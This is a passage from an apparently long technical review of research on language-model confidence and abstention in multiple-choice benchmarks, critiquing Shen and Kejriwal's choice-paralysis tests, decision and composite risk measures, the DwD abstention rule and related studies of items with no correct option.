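Shen and Kejriwal use their lists of 5, 10 and 15 options to test for choice paralysis, a term they borrow from research on people who struggle to decide when they have too many options. A model has it if its confidence in the correct option is significantly lower on a longer list than on a shorter one.

Their formula for the size of choice paralysis has the wrong sign. They define it as $\hat{c}_p - \hat{c}$, where $\hat{c}$ is the confidence in the correct option before the change and $\hat{c}_p$ is the confidence afterwards. If confidence falls from 0.90 to 0.60, this gives −0.30. But they also say that choice paralysis is negative when confidence rises, which is only true if the formula is $\hat{c} - \hat{c}_p$. That is presumably what they meant, and it gives +0.30 here.

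Each setting was tested five times on samples of 50 items. With five options, four of them drawn at random from other items, RoBERTa did better on every benchmark except PIQA than it had with the original items, probably because the tempting original wrong options were gone. As the number of options rose from 5 to 10 to 15, its confidence in the correct one fell roughly linearly.

Wrong options taken from items with similar prompts lowered performance more. With only five such options, performance fell significantly on every benchmark except aNLI, where RoBERTa stayed within 20% of its original performance even with 15. Shen and Kejriwal also measured how often the correct option was among the model's top k choices. On HellaSwag with 15 options, this rate typically matched the model's original accuracy only when k reached six.

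How much of this is paralysis? Confidence in the right option will fall as a list grows even if the model's opinion of every option stays the same, because the confidences must sum to 1. Suppose each wrong option gets a raw score 2% as large as the correct one's. With n options, the confidence in the correct one is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 0.02\,(n-1)},$$

which is 0.93 for 5 options, 0.85 for 10 and 0.78 for 15. That is close to a straight line too. RoBERTa models normally score each option separately, together with the prompt, and combine the scores only at the end. If this ensemble did the same, it never read the list as a whole, and the comparison with an overwhelmed shopper breaks down.

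In 2024, Shen and Kejriwal repeated the test with RoBERTa and GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT. They reported accuracy, which doesn't have to fall in this way. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a generative model, gave only a rough estimate of its confidence. They again used samples of 50 items, with three repetitions, and the pattern was similar. Both models improved on most benchmarks with five random options and got worse with longer lists, especially at 15. Five options with similar distractors lowered both models' accuracy on every benchmark, except for GPT-3.5-Turbo on aNLI.

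Some loss of accuracy comes from guessing alone. *ArchitectureIQ* (2026), a benchmark on an unrelated subject, varied the number of options k and found that the accuracy of four models closely followed

$$\text{acc}(k) \approx a + \frac{1-a}{k},$$

where a is the share of questions on which the model is sure of the answer, and it guesses on the rest. A model with a = 0.8 would score 0.90 with two options, 0.84 with five, 0.82 with ten and 0.81 with fifteen, without being any more confused. So PIQA, which normally has two options, should look worse with five. But guessing predicts that the curve flattens out, with a loss of less than one point between 10 and 15 options, and Shen and Kejriwal found a marked decline there. The extra options must have attracted the models away from answers they would otherwise have given. Whether that deserves the name paralysis is doubtful, since every added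 option is also one more chance for a wrong answer to look good.

### What the options give away

Shen and Kejriwal checked three simple explanations for why a model would prefer the old answer to a question it isn't given. The correct option was not more common in one position. On PIQA, for example, the first option was correct 49.5% of the time. The options that RoBERTa chose were slightly, but not significantly, longer than those it rejected. The words in the chosen and rejected options had nearly identical frequencies, with correlations of 0.982 to 0.997. They concluded that surface irregularities probably don't explain the bias, and left open whether the model had learned hidden patterns during fine-tuning or earlier.

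These checks rule out less than they seem to. Common words such as "the" and "to" dominate any comparison of word frequencies, so two sets of options can correlate almost perfectly and still differ in the words that matter. None of the checks would catch an ungrammatical or absurd option.

Many of HellaSwag's machine-written wrong options can be ruled out without seeing the question. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Flash annotate all 10,042 test items and checked a sample against human annotators. Gemini found grammar or spelling errors in the wrong options of 68.6% of items and in 24.1% of the correct options. It rated wrong options as utterly implausible in 85.1% of items. One of these options recommends "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats" for a car.

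When Chizhov and colleagues removed the prompts, about 68% of model predictions on HellaSwag stayed the same. Many of these unchanged predictions were wrong, which counts against the idea that the models had memorised the answers.

Other researchers have measured this on HellaSwag in different ways. Balepur and colleagues, who tested LLaMA-2 in 2024, also trained a smaller model, T5-Large, on the options alone. Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, replaced every token of the question with a mask and averaged the results from three open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Chance is 0.25 in all of these tests.

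| Model | HellaSwag accuracy without the question | Source |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Large, trained on options alone | 0.72 | Balepur and colleagues |
| RoBERTa ensemble, fine-tuned | 0.66 | Shen and Kejriwal |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.65 | Chizhov and colleagues |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 0.59 | Balepur and colleagues |
| Average of three small models | 0.58 | Song and Park |
| UnifiedQA | 0.34 | Shen and Kejriwal |

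The T5 result is the most relevant to the 2022 study because it shows that a model can learn from HellaSwag's training items to pick the right answer 72% of the time without ever seeing a question. This is enough to explain RoBERTa's 66%, since RoBERTa could learn the same cues during fine-tuning. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) also reports significant accuracy for models fine-tuned on only the options of several other popular benchmarks. But HellaSwag is an extreme case. On ARC, T5-Large stayed close to the baseline of always guessing the most common letter. When the question was removed, the accuracy of Song and Park's models fell from 91.4% to 40.5% on ARC, but only from 73.3% to 58.0% on HellaSwag.

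On PIQA, common sense can be enough to pick the correct option without seeing the question. One item quoted in Shen and Kejriwal's 2024 paper asks how to prepare a steak, and its two options differ only in whether the steak comes out of warm or cold storage. Someone with common sense would pick cold storage even without the question. Gemma 3 12B scored 0.86 on PIQA with the questions and 0.77 without them, according to Chizhov and colleagues. Some of what Shen and Kejriwal count as bias on this benchmark is probably the knowledge that PIQA is supposed to test.

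Newer models can also reason about the options before they answer. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models the answer options from ARC and two other benchmarks without the questions. All the models scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Reasoning significantly raised accuracy in 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark, and longer reasoning added little.

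The written reasoning shows both crude and sensible strategies. Given the options car engine, refrigerator, frying pan and glass bottle, without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly picked the engine because it was the only one not found in a kitchen. The missing question was about exothermic reactions. This strategy no longer worked when the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove. Models also recalled facts, eliminated false statements and guessed the missing question. On ARC, when a model guessed a question and got the item right, its guess matched the original in meaning 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it got the item wrong. Shallow cues like the kitchen one were more common when models answered incorrectly. The written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, although it passed the consistency checks that the researchers tried.

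The researchers also added "I don't know" as a fifth option. Across six models on ARC, accuracy with reasoning fell by at most 4.4 percentage points and sometimes rose slightly. They infer that the models were confident enough to avoid the new option. That doesn't quite follow, because a model could switch many of its wrong answers to "I don't know" without losing accuracy. The prompt also told models to use "any strategy necessary" to find the correct answer, which gave them little encouragement to abstain.

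Training can reduce a model's reliance on such cues. Shah, Gupta and Roth (2020), in *What do we expect from Multiple-choice QA Systems?*, had already found that a leading multiple-choice model fell short of their expectations when its inputs were stripped of information. After they changed its training to make it rely more on its inputs, the model met those expectations better and did about as well as before on ordinary items.

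Cues in the options can justify some confidence in the old answer, but if RoBERTa was sensibly guessing the hidden question, its confidence should match its pseudo-accuracy. On aNLI without prompts, the threshold of 0.88 implies an average MaxProb of at least 0.76, by the same derivation as before, but the model picked the old answer on only 64% of items. It was therefore overconfident by at least 12 percentage points, even allowing for such guessing. For PIQA and HellaSwag, the same calculation gives minimum averages of 0.52 and 0.64, which are below the pseudo-accuracies of 0.73 and 0.66. We therefore can't tell from the published figures whether RoBERTa was overconfident on those two benchmarks or just good at guessing the hidden question.

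## Decision risk and composite risk: scoring when a model should answer

A preference for one wrong option does little harm if the model never gives that option as its answer. In 2023, Shen and Kejriwal therefore turned to scoring whether a model should answer an item at all, and they extended this work in 2024. They split answering into two steps. First, a decision rule determines whether the model answers or abstains. If the model answers, a selection rule picks the option with the highest confidence.

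RoBERTa has no decision rule of its own, so it always answers. A chatbot has a built-in rule that outsiders can't inspect, but they can see its effect when the chatbot replies that none of the options seems correct.

### Two kinds of mistake

Let d be 1 if the decision rule answers and 0 if it abstains. Let h be 1 if the item has a correct option and 0 if it has none, and let s be 1 if the model's top option is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The two definitions then come down to

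$$\text{decision risk} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } d \neq h\\ 0 & \text{if } d = h\end{cases} \qquad\qquad \text{composite risk} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } d \neq s\\ 0 & \text{if } d = s\end{cases}$$

Decision risk means answering an item with no correct option or skipping an item that has one. Shen and Kejriwal introduced it to capture inherent risk, the chance of error that comes from the question itself. Composite risk applies only to items with a correct option. It occurs when a rule lets through a wrong answer or holds back a right one.

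Four summary figures follow from these definitions. Decision accuracy covers original and altered items, and the other three cover only the originals.

- Decision accuracy is $P(d = h)$, the share of items without decision risk.
- Risk sensitivity is $P(d = 1 \mid s = 1)$, the share of would-be right answers that the rule lets through.
- Risk specificity is $P(d = 0 \mid s = 0)$, the share of would-be wrong answers that it holds back.
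- The relative risk ratio (RRR) is $P(s = 0 \mid d = 1) \,/\, P(s = 1 \mid d = 0)$, the error rate among the answered items divided by the rate of right answers among the skipped ones.

Here is a made-up set of five original items and five altered ones.

| Items | Has a correct option | Top option | Decision | Decision risk | Composite risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | yes | right | answer | 0 | 0 |
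| 3 | yes | right | abstain | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | yes | wrong | answer | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | yes | wrong | abstain | 1 | 0 |
| 6, 7, 8 | no | wrong | abstain | 0 | – |
| 9, 10 | no | wrong | answer | 1 | – |

Items 3, 5, 9 and 10 carry decision risk, so decision accuracy is 6/10. Two of the five original items carry composite risk. Among these five, the rule answers two of the three that the model would get right, so its sensitivity is 0.67, and skips one of the two that the model would get wrong, so its specificity is 0.50. One of its three answers is wrong, and one of the two items it skips would have been right, so the RRR is (1/3) / (1/2) = 0.67.

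Items 4 and 5 show that the two risks can conflict. When an item has a correct option but the model would pick a wrong one, answering adds to composite risk and abstaining adds to decision risk. If the model is 80% accurate, any rule will therefore add to one risk or the other on a fifth of the original items. A rule that minimises decision risk must answer questions that the model will get wrong.

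Both definitions also treat their two mistakes as equally bad, which Shen and Kejriwal acknowledge won't suit every application. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the expected composite risk is 1 − p for answering and p for abstaining, so the best rule is to answer whenever p is above 0.5. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) makes this threshold adjustable. With a threshold of τ, a right answer scores 1 − τ, a wrong one −τ and an abstention 0, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when p exceeds τ. Composite risk corresponds to τ = 0.5. Kim and Jung's scoring of 4, −1 and 0 is the same rule with τ = 0.2, multiplied by five. At τ = 0.85, a right answer scores 0.15 and a wrong one −0.85, which might suit a medical question better.

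### GPT-3.5-Turbo's own decision rule

Before adding their own rule, Shen and Kejriwal checked how GPT-3.5-Turbo decides whether to answer. It answered 88.7% of the no-answer items, and its decision accuracy was 55.7%, little better than a coin flip.

These two figures also reveal how it treated the ordinary items. On a set with equal numbers of original and altered items, decision accuracy is the average of the share of originals answered, x, and the share of altered items skipped:

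$$\frac{x + (1 - 0.887)}{2} = 0.557 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = 1.001.$$

Allowing for rounding, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered nearly every ordinary item, whereas deciding by coin flip would have skipped half of them. It abstained on only 11.3% of the no-answer items, but almost all of its abstentions were correct.

Decision accuracy hides this, and newer studies tend to report the two halves separately. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) uses an abstention rate, measured on queries that call for abstention, and an over-abstention rate, measured on answerable ones. For GPT-3.5-Turbo these would be 11.3% and about zero. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), a multiple-choice benchmark on Arctic science, also reports abstention precision, the share of abstentions that occur when no valid option is available, which would be close to 100% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. The benchmark's abstention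 recall is harder to interpret because it divides appropriate abstentions by appropriate abstentions plus all wrong answers. A model with less knowledge of Arctic science therefore gets a lower recall even if it detects missing answers equally well.

The 88.7% figure is for GPT-3.5-Turbo, a model several generations old, with one prompt. Eltahir and colleagues' experiments showed how much results can depend on the way a model is offered the option to abstain.

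Researchers can estimate a chatbot's built-in rule for when to answer by observing its behaviour, although Shen and Kejriwal call such rules unpredictable from a user's standpoint. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) fitted a statistical model to GPT-4o's abstentions. GPT-4o abstained half the time when its calibrated confidence was about 77%, and its abstention rate changed gradually around that point. Confidence predicted abstention far better than question difficulty did. In the adjustable scoring rule, this corresponds to τ = 0.77, so GPT-4o behaved as if a wrong answer were about 3.3 times as bad as a right answer is good (0.77 / 0.23). Composite risk would penalise this caution, because it counts every right answer withheld at a confidence between 50% and 77% as a mistake.

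### A rule trained on altered items

Shen and Kejriwal's own decision rule is called DwD, short for "deciding when to decide". It is a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. They trained it on equal numbers of original items, labelled 1, and altered items, labelled 0. Each training run used only one way of altering items. DwD's confidence that the model should answer is the share of trees that vote "original".

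In the 2023 version, DwD's inputs are

- the length of the prompt and of the model's predicted answer,
- the standard deviation of the model's confidences across the options,
- the similarity between the prompt and each option, according to a separate small language model that turns texts into vectors, and
- the standard deviation of those similarities.

The 2024 version adds the individual confidences and the text vectors themselves. In both versions the confidences used in training come from RoBERTa.

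They compared DwD with a coin flip and two other rules. The first rule is the earlier threshold on the standard deviation of the confidences. The second, an older design called a calibrator, is also a random forest, but its only inputs are the two lengths and the confidences.

The table gives decision accuracies with RoBERTa, where guessing would score 0.50. The first number in each cell is the accuracy on new items altered in the same way as the training items. The second is the average accuracy across the two types of alteration that the rule had not seen.

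| Trained on | Benchmark | Confidence spread | Calibrator | DwD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-Question | PIQA | 0.53 / 0.49 | 0.95 / 0.50 | 0.97 / 0.51 |
| | aNLI | 0.59 / 0.56 | 1.00 / 0.50 | 1.00 / 0.50 |
| | SocialIQA | 0.71 / 0.58 | 1.00 / 0.50 | 1.00 / 0.50 |
| | HellaSwag | 0.58 / 0.62 | 1.00 / 0.50 | 1.00 / 0.50 |
| Wrong-Question | PIQA | 0.55 / 0.48 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.83 / 0.68 |
| | aNLI | 0.64 / 0.54 | 0.63 / 0.52 | 0.94 / 0.77 |
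| | SocialIQA | 0.60 / 0.58 | 0.62 / 0.58 | 0.79 / 0.62 |
| | HellaSwag | 0.61 / 0.61 | 0.73 / 0.69 | 0.94 / 0.75 |
| No-Right-Answer | PIQA | 0.41 / 0.54 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.84 / 0.63 |
| | aNLI | 0.46 / 0.63 | 0.51 / 0.52 | 0.83 / 0.89 |
| | SocialIQA | 0.55 / 0.66 | 0.50 / 0.57 | 0.63 / 0.67 |
| | HellaSwag | 0.63 / 0.57 | 0.66 / 0.65 | 0.82 / 0.90 |

When trained on items with an empty prompt, both forests are almost perfect on other empty-prompt items and useless on the rest, presumably because they rely on prompt length. Every Wrong-Question and No-Right-Answer item has a prompt, so the forests answer all of them along with all the originals, which gives exactly 0.50. The confidence threshold can't use prompt length, and it does better than DwD on unseen alterations in three of the four benchmarks.

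DwD scores much higher when trained on the other two kinds of item. Trained on Wrong-Question items, it scores 0.79 to 0.94 on that alteration and 0.62 to 0.77 on unseen ones. The rules trained on No-Right-Answer items transfer even better, and on three benchmarks they score higher on unseen alterations than on the one they were trained on.

The 2024 paper drops No-Question but reports the same results for unseen alterations, so these averages presumably still include items with an empty prompt. They therefore don't show how Wrong-Question training scores on No-Right-Answer items alone, which would be the most informative result.

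### What DwD detects

DwD could score well by recognising either that the model is unsure or that someone has tampered with the item. The comparison with the calibrator points to the second. On benchmarks with two options, the calibrator's confidences already determine their standard deviation, so all the information that DwD adds in the 2023 version comes from the text and none from RoBERTa's confidence. Adding the text information raised accuracy on Wrong-Question items from 0.63 to 0.94 on aNLI and from 0.56 to 0.83 on PIQA.

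Similarity between prompt and options is an obvious clue to both alterations. A borrowed prompt matches none of the options and, as Shen and Kejriwal noted in 2022, a borrowed option stands out from the rest. This may also explain why No-Right-Answer training transfers well, since a forest that has learned to flag a question when one option is unlike the prompt will also flag it when all of them are.

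Such clues help to catch mismatched questions and options, but they don't show that RoBERTa's confidence, or any adjusted version of it, tracks the absence of an answer. Shen and Kejriwal (2024) partly concede this, writing that training on artificial examples may lead DwD to prioritise detecting ambiguity over answerability. In one of their examples of failure, DwD abstained on a PIQA item about whether to make a funnel from the top or the bottom half of a plastic bottle, although RoBERTa and GPT-3.5-Turbo would both have answered correctly.

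Predictors of a model's errors have a similar weakness. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, tried to predict whether Llama 3 8B would answer a question correctly without using any information from Llama. They gave the question to a separate text encoder with 22.7 million parameters and trained a classifier on its output. They measured the predictions by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen question Llama answered correctly gets a higher score than one it answered wrongly, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On five sets of short factual questions, the AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.83. Much of this came from cues such as subject matter. On ParaRel, the set with the highest score, the AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.58 when the training and test questions covered different domains.

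Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, found that the words of a question alone predicted whether it was answerable with an AUROC of 0.87 on SelfAware, a benchmark that takes its answerable and unanswerable questions from different sources. On CREPE, where both kinds of question come from the same internet forum, the AUROC was only 0.59. A similar control for DwD would be to retrain it without RoBERTa's confidences. If its accuracy hardly changed, that would show it can detect altered text without using a language model's confidence.

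### Does DwD predict the model's mistakes?

Composite risk partly tests this, because it uses only unaltered items. A useful rule should let through most answers the model would get right and few it would get wrong. The table shows the share of each that DwD let through after Wrong-Question training. The "right" columns are its sensitivity, and the "wrong" columns are one minus its specificity.

| Benchmark | RoBERTa, right | RoBERTa, wrong | GPT-3.5-Turbo, right | GPT-3.5-Turbo, wrong |
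|---|---|---|---|---|
| aNLI | 92.8% | 42.0% | 91.2% | 88.0% |
| HellaSwag | 95.9% | 31.6% | 95.4% | 94.6% |
| PIQA | 83.6% | 42.4% | 82.6% | 79.4% |
| SocialIQA | 78.1% | 46.9% | 75.8% | 76.9% |

With RoBERTa, DwD separates right from wrong answers fairly well, even though its training labels contain no information about which answers were right. Some items that are hard for RoBERTa probably resemble the altered items, in their text or in RoBERTa's confidences.

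With GPT-3.5-Turbo, DwD no longer separates right answers from wrong ones. It lets both through about equally often, and its specificity is only 0.05 to 0.23. The high sensitivity that Shen and Kejriwal report comes from answering nearly everything, so it is weak evidence for their claim that DwD generalises well to this model. After No-Right-Answer training, DwD did slightly worse than chance on HellaSwag, letting through 83.0% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's wrong answers and 72.7% of its right ones.

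The RoBERTa results would be more convincing if they were compared with a confidence threshold chosen to separate right answers from wrong ones. Shen and Kejriwal chose theirs to separate original items from altered ones, which may make it a poor test of whether an answer is right. On PIQA, the threshold trained on Wrong-Question items accepted 73% of the wrong answers and only 59% of the right ones, as if RoBERTa were more confident when it was wrong. That would be unusual, since classifiers using only the confidence in an answer told right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.84 in the five newer models that Wagner tested.

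### The relative risk ratio

Shen and Kejriwal take an RRR significantly below 1 as a sign that a rule reduces composite risk. But a coin flip usually passes this test too. If a model has accuracy a and the rule ignores whether its answer is right, a share 1 − a of the answered items will be wrong and a share a of the skipped ones would have been right. So

$$\text{RRR}_{\text{coin}} = \frac{1 - a}{a},$$

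which is below 1 for any model that is right more than half the time. For a model with 80% accuracy, it is 0.25.

The 2023 paper includes results for a coin flip, and the 2024 version leaves them out of its tables. With RoBERTa, they are close to DwD's:

| Rule | aNLI | HellaSwag | PIQA | SocialIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.241 | 0.212 | 0.322 | 0.289 |
| Confidence spread, Wrong-Question | 0.242 | 0.195 | 0.348 | 0.325 |
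| DwD, Wrong-Question | 0.237 | 0.182 | 0.308 | 0.257 |

By the formula, the coin's ratios correspond to accuracies of 76% to 83%, which fits RoBERTa's known performance. Shen and Kejriwal take DwD's average of 0.246 to mean that the risk when it answers is about 25% of the risk when it abstains. By that reasoning, the coin's average of 0.266 would mean that tossing a coin reduces the risk to about 27% of the risk when abstaining.

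The problem is that the ratio compares two different events. StatPearls, the medical reference work that Shen and Kejriwal cite for the measure, defines relative risk as the probability of an event in one group divided by the probability of the same event in another. If 17% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers develop lung cancer, the relative risk is 17, and a value of 1 means no difference. The equivalent here would be

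$$\frac{P(s = 0 \mid d = 1)}{P(s = 0 \mid d = 0)},$$

the error rate among answered items over the error rate among skipped ones. A coin flip scores 1, as it should.

The RRR can even get worse when a rule improves. Suppose the rule in the ten-item example also lets the model answer item 3, which it would get right, and nothing else changes. One in four of the model's answers to original items is now wrong, and it would also have gotten the only skipped original item wrong. The usual relative risk falls from 0.67 to 0.25, but the RRR rises from 0.67 to infinity because its denominator is now zero.

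The RRR makes DwD look worse than it is with RoBERTa. If RoBERTa's accuracy on aNLI is 81%, DwD's sensitivity and specificity imply that about 10% of the answers it allows are wrong, compared with 66% of those it withholds. The relative risk, as usually defined, is therefore 0.15, far better than the 1 expected from choosing at random.

Some of the published figures for GPT-3.5-Turbo are inconsistent. Sensitivity, specificity and accuracy determine the RRR, so we can calculate accuracy from the RRR, sensitivity and specificity. On HellaSwag, this gives an accuracy of about 65% with the Wrong-Question rule and 84% with the No-Right-Answer rule. The two should match on the same items, because each rule filters the model's answers only after it has given them. Either Shen and Kejriwal scored the two rules on different sets of answers, or some of the numbers are wrong.

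### The headline figures

Shen and Kejriwal's main claim in both versions is that DwD lets a model answer an extra 20.1% of low-risk items and skip 19.8% of high-risk items that it would have got wrong. Averaging the results in their tables gives similar figures. With RoBERTa, DwD's average sensitivity is 20.0 percentage points higher than the average for the other rules, including the coin flip, and its average specificity is 19.7 points higher. If the claim comes from these averages, it describes RoBERTa on unaltered items and compares DwD with the average of the other rules, not the best one.

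The two versions also give different margins. In the 2023 version, DwD reduces decision risk by 28.3% for the alterations used in training and by 18.9% for unseen ones, and reduces composite risk for ChatGPT by 17.9%. In the 2024 version, the margins are "up to" 25.3% for decision risk and 16.6% for composite risk. The results for DwD are the same in both versions, so the change can't come from new data.

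The choice of baselines probably explains part of the discrepancy. Excluding No-Question training, decision accuracy on unseen alterations averages 0.738 for DwD and 0.572 for the confidence threshold and the calibrator. The difference is the 16.6 points reported in the 2024 version. Adding the coin flip as a third baseline gives the 18.9 points reported in 2023. The 25.3 points match the gap between DwD and the first two baselines on the alterations used in training. The 2024 paper therefore seems to have labelled a decision risk result on unseen alterations as a composite risk result.

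### Risk-coverage curves

Sensitivity and specificity describe a rule at one threshold. A risk-coverage curve shows what happens as the threshold moves. Coverage is the share of items that the system answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. For N items with confidences $g_i$ and a threshold t, they are

$$\text{coverage}(t) = \frac{\#\{i : g_i \ge t\}}{N}, \qquad \text{selective risk}(t) = \frac{\#\{i : g_i \ge t \text{ and answer } i \text{ is wrong}\}}{\#\{i : g_i \ge t\}}.$$

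If confidence is informative, the risk falls as the system answers fewer items, whereas random confidence leaves the risk unchanged on average. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) still uses this method. It reports the risk at 80% and 90% coverage and the area under the whole risk-coverage curve, where a smaller area is better.

The area has a flaw. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, show that it gives too much weight to mistakes made with high confidence. Take ten answers ranked by confidence, one of them wrong, and average the selective risk at coverages of 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. If the least confident answer is the wrong one, the average is 0.01. If it is the most confident one, the average is

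$$\frac{1}{10}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{10}\right) \approx 0.29,$$

which is 29 times as high. Traub and colleagues propose dividing the number of wrong answers by all N items at every threshold, including the skipped ones. The two averages are then 0.01 and 0.10, in proportion to the number of thresholds at which the mistake gets through. This changed the ranking of confidence measures on five of their six datasets.

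Shen and Kejriwal plot risk-coverage curves for DwD with RoBERTa and conclude that DwD can "drastically decrease" errors. In their HellaSwag example, DwD abstains from "1.8% of incorrect instances" at 90% coverage and 3.3% at 85%. If these are shares of all items, the improvement over random abstention is small. RoBERTa gets about 17.5% of HellaSwag items wrong, so skipping a random 10% of items would avoid errors on about 1.8% of all items, and skipping 15% would avoid errors on 2.6%.

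The figures are also hard to reconcile with DwD's sensitivity and specificity on the same benchmark. After Wrong-Question training, these rates imply that DwD answers about 85% of the items and withholds wrong answers on 12% of all items, far more than 3.3%. The example may describe the No-Right-Answer version, since the curves cover both.

### Separate limits for separate mistakes

Decision risk counts any question with a correct option as one the model should answer, even if the model will get it wrong. Wagner avoids this by sorting questions into three groups: answerable questions the model gets right, answerable questions it gets wrong, and unanswerable questions. Under a good rule, the model answers the first group and skips the other two for different reasons, so each skipped group has its own limit.

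In the ten-item example, the rule lets the model answer 2 of the 3 questions it would get right, 1 of the 2 it would get wrong, and 2 of the 5 that have no correct option. The first rate is Shen and Kejriwal's sensitivity, and the second is one minus their specificity. They reported the third as 88.7% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. These three rates are enough to choose a rule if one also knows how common each kind of question is and how serious each mistake would be.

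Wagner required a rule to answer at most 15% of the unanswerable questions and at most 50% of the questions that the model would get wrong, and used separate data to check statistically that it stayed within both limits. One rule answers only if a score for answerability and a score for confidence in the answer both clear their thresholds. With Llama 3.1 8B, it answered 12 of the 16 test questions that the model would get right, compared with 5 for a threshold on confidence alone. A rule that combined both scores into one number did about as well, answering 13. The 50% limit is lenient, but Wagner could not certify a stricter one for any of the five models, partly because each certification sample contained only 18 to 22 questions that the model would get wrong.

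## Tests with altered answer options on large generative models

A chatbot can write any reply, so a researcher can give it a faulty item and see whether it points out the fault. Researchers can alter the options in two ways that are easy to confuse. One leaves only wrong options, as in the no-answer items described so far. The other replaces the correct option with "none of the others", which then becomes the correct answer.

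| | No-answer item | None-of-the-others item |
|---|---|---|
| Options for "Who was the first president of the United States?" | Obama, Presley, Kenyatta, Jackson | Obama, none of the others, Kenyatta, Jackson |
| Right response | object that nothing fits | pick "none of the others" |
| Ideal stated confidence in the option chosen | 0% | close to 100% |
| Credit for the right response under ordinary grading | none | full |

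A model that knows about Washington should stay confident on a none-of-the-others item, because one option is still correct. Lower confidence would count against the model. The wording also gives the model a hint that the answer may be missing. Kadavath and colleagues used this kind of item in their "none of the above" experiment.

### When every option is wrong

In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024) gave models questions with two wrong options and told them to reply only with A or B. One question was 0 + 0, with the options 1 and 4. They used simple additions, 400 questions from MMLU (a benchmark of academic subjects) and 200 medical exam questions. They counted a reply as a success if it pointed out that neither option was correct or gave the correct answer anyway. The table shows success rates on the additions under three versions of the prompt, and accuracy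 on control items that had one correct option.

| Model | Warned that the answer may be missing | No hint | Told to pick one regardless | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99% | 0.1% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 97% | 65% | 57% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 100% | 43% | 92% | 95% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, base | 99% | 92% | 95% | 100% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, instruction-tuned | 30% | 12% | 43% | 86% |
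| DeepSeekMath 7B, also trained on preferences | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These models are now old, but one sentence of warning raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 0.1% to 99%, so it must have been able to detect that the correct sum was missing from the options. Without the warning, it followed the instruction as given. The score therefore depends heavily on how closely a model follows instructions, and on how the instruction is worded. Llama 3.1 405B averaged 80% over six versions of the instruction, compared with 43% for the original.

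Góral and colleagues conclude that training a model to be helpful can impair its judgement, because base models (which have had no such training) often did better. It is hard to be sure of this from their score, because a base model that ignores the instruction and writes "0" gets full marks without having considered the options. The DeepSeekMath results are also mixed, since instruction tuning lowered the score but further training on human preferences raised it to 100%.

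Fifty people took a similar test, with 27 ordinary questions and three that had no correct option. They spotted 2.02 of the three on average, and 14 of them spotted none. The other 36 must therefore have spotted 101 out of a possible 108 between them, so at least 29 people spotted all three. These figures contradict the paper's claim that over 80% of participants struggled.

The study examines confidence only briefly. When the prompt included a warning that the options might be wrong, GPT-4o gave its response a higher probability and GPT-4o mini gave its response a lower one. This comparison changes only the warning, not the options, so it doesn't show whether confidence falls when the correct option is removed.

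Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, built similar tests for models that answer questions about images. They altered items from an existing benchmark in three ways:

- They deleted the correct option, much as in No-Right-Answer but with nothing borrowed to fill the gap.
- They swapped in the options of another question, which produces the same mismatch as Wrong-Question.
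- They paired the question with an unrelated image, such as a question about where an artefact was dug up and a picture of Pikachu.

They manually removed items that still made sense, leaving 2,095. Their main measure is dual accuracy, the share of pairs in which a model answers the original correctly and declines the altered version. This keeps a model from scoring well by declining everything, and it gives no credit for declining a question the model couldn't have answered anyway. The table shows dual accuracy when the correct option is missing. Its first column gives accuracy on the original items under a prompt designed to maximise it, as a rough ceiling on dual accuracy.

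| Model | Ceiling | No hint | "None of the above" listed | Instruction to reject bad options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 74.4% | 0.6% | 38.8% | 37.1% |
| CogVLM 17B | 71.5% | 0.5% | 39.3% | 3.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 84.3% | 53.2% | 29.9% | 55.2% |
| GPT-4V | 80.0% | 49.0% | 50.5% | 56.1% |

Listing "none of the above" as an option greatly improved CogVLM's performance but badly hurt LLaVA-NeXT 34B's, so neither format is neutral for comparing them. Without a hint, GPT-4V did better on mismatched options (61.2%) and mismatched images (62.4%) than on missing answers. This fits the earlier finding that models easily dismiss unrelated options, since the options left after the correct answer is deleted were written to be tempting. Miyai and colleagues measured only accuracy. *Dr. No* (2026) was still using their benchmark in November 2026, to test a way of steering such models towards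 abstention.

Newer text models do better, at least when the prompt invites them to abstain. In Kim and Jung's test, GPT-5 chose a wrong option only 11.6% of the time.

### When "none of the others" is correct

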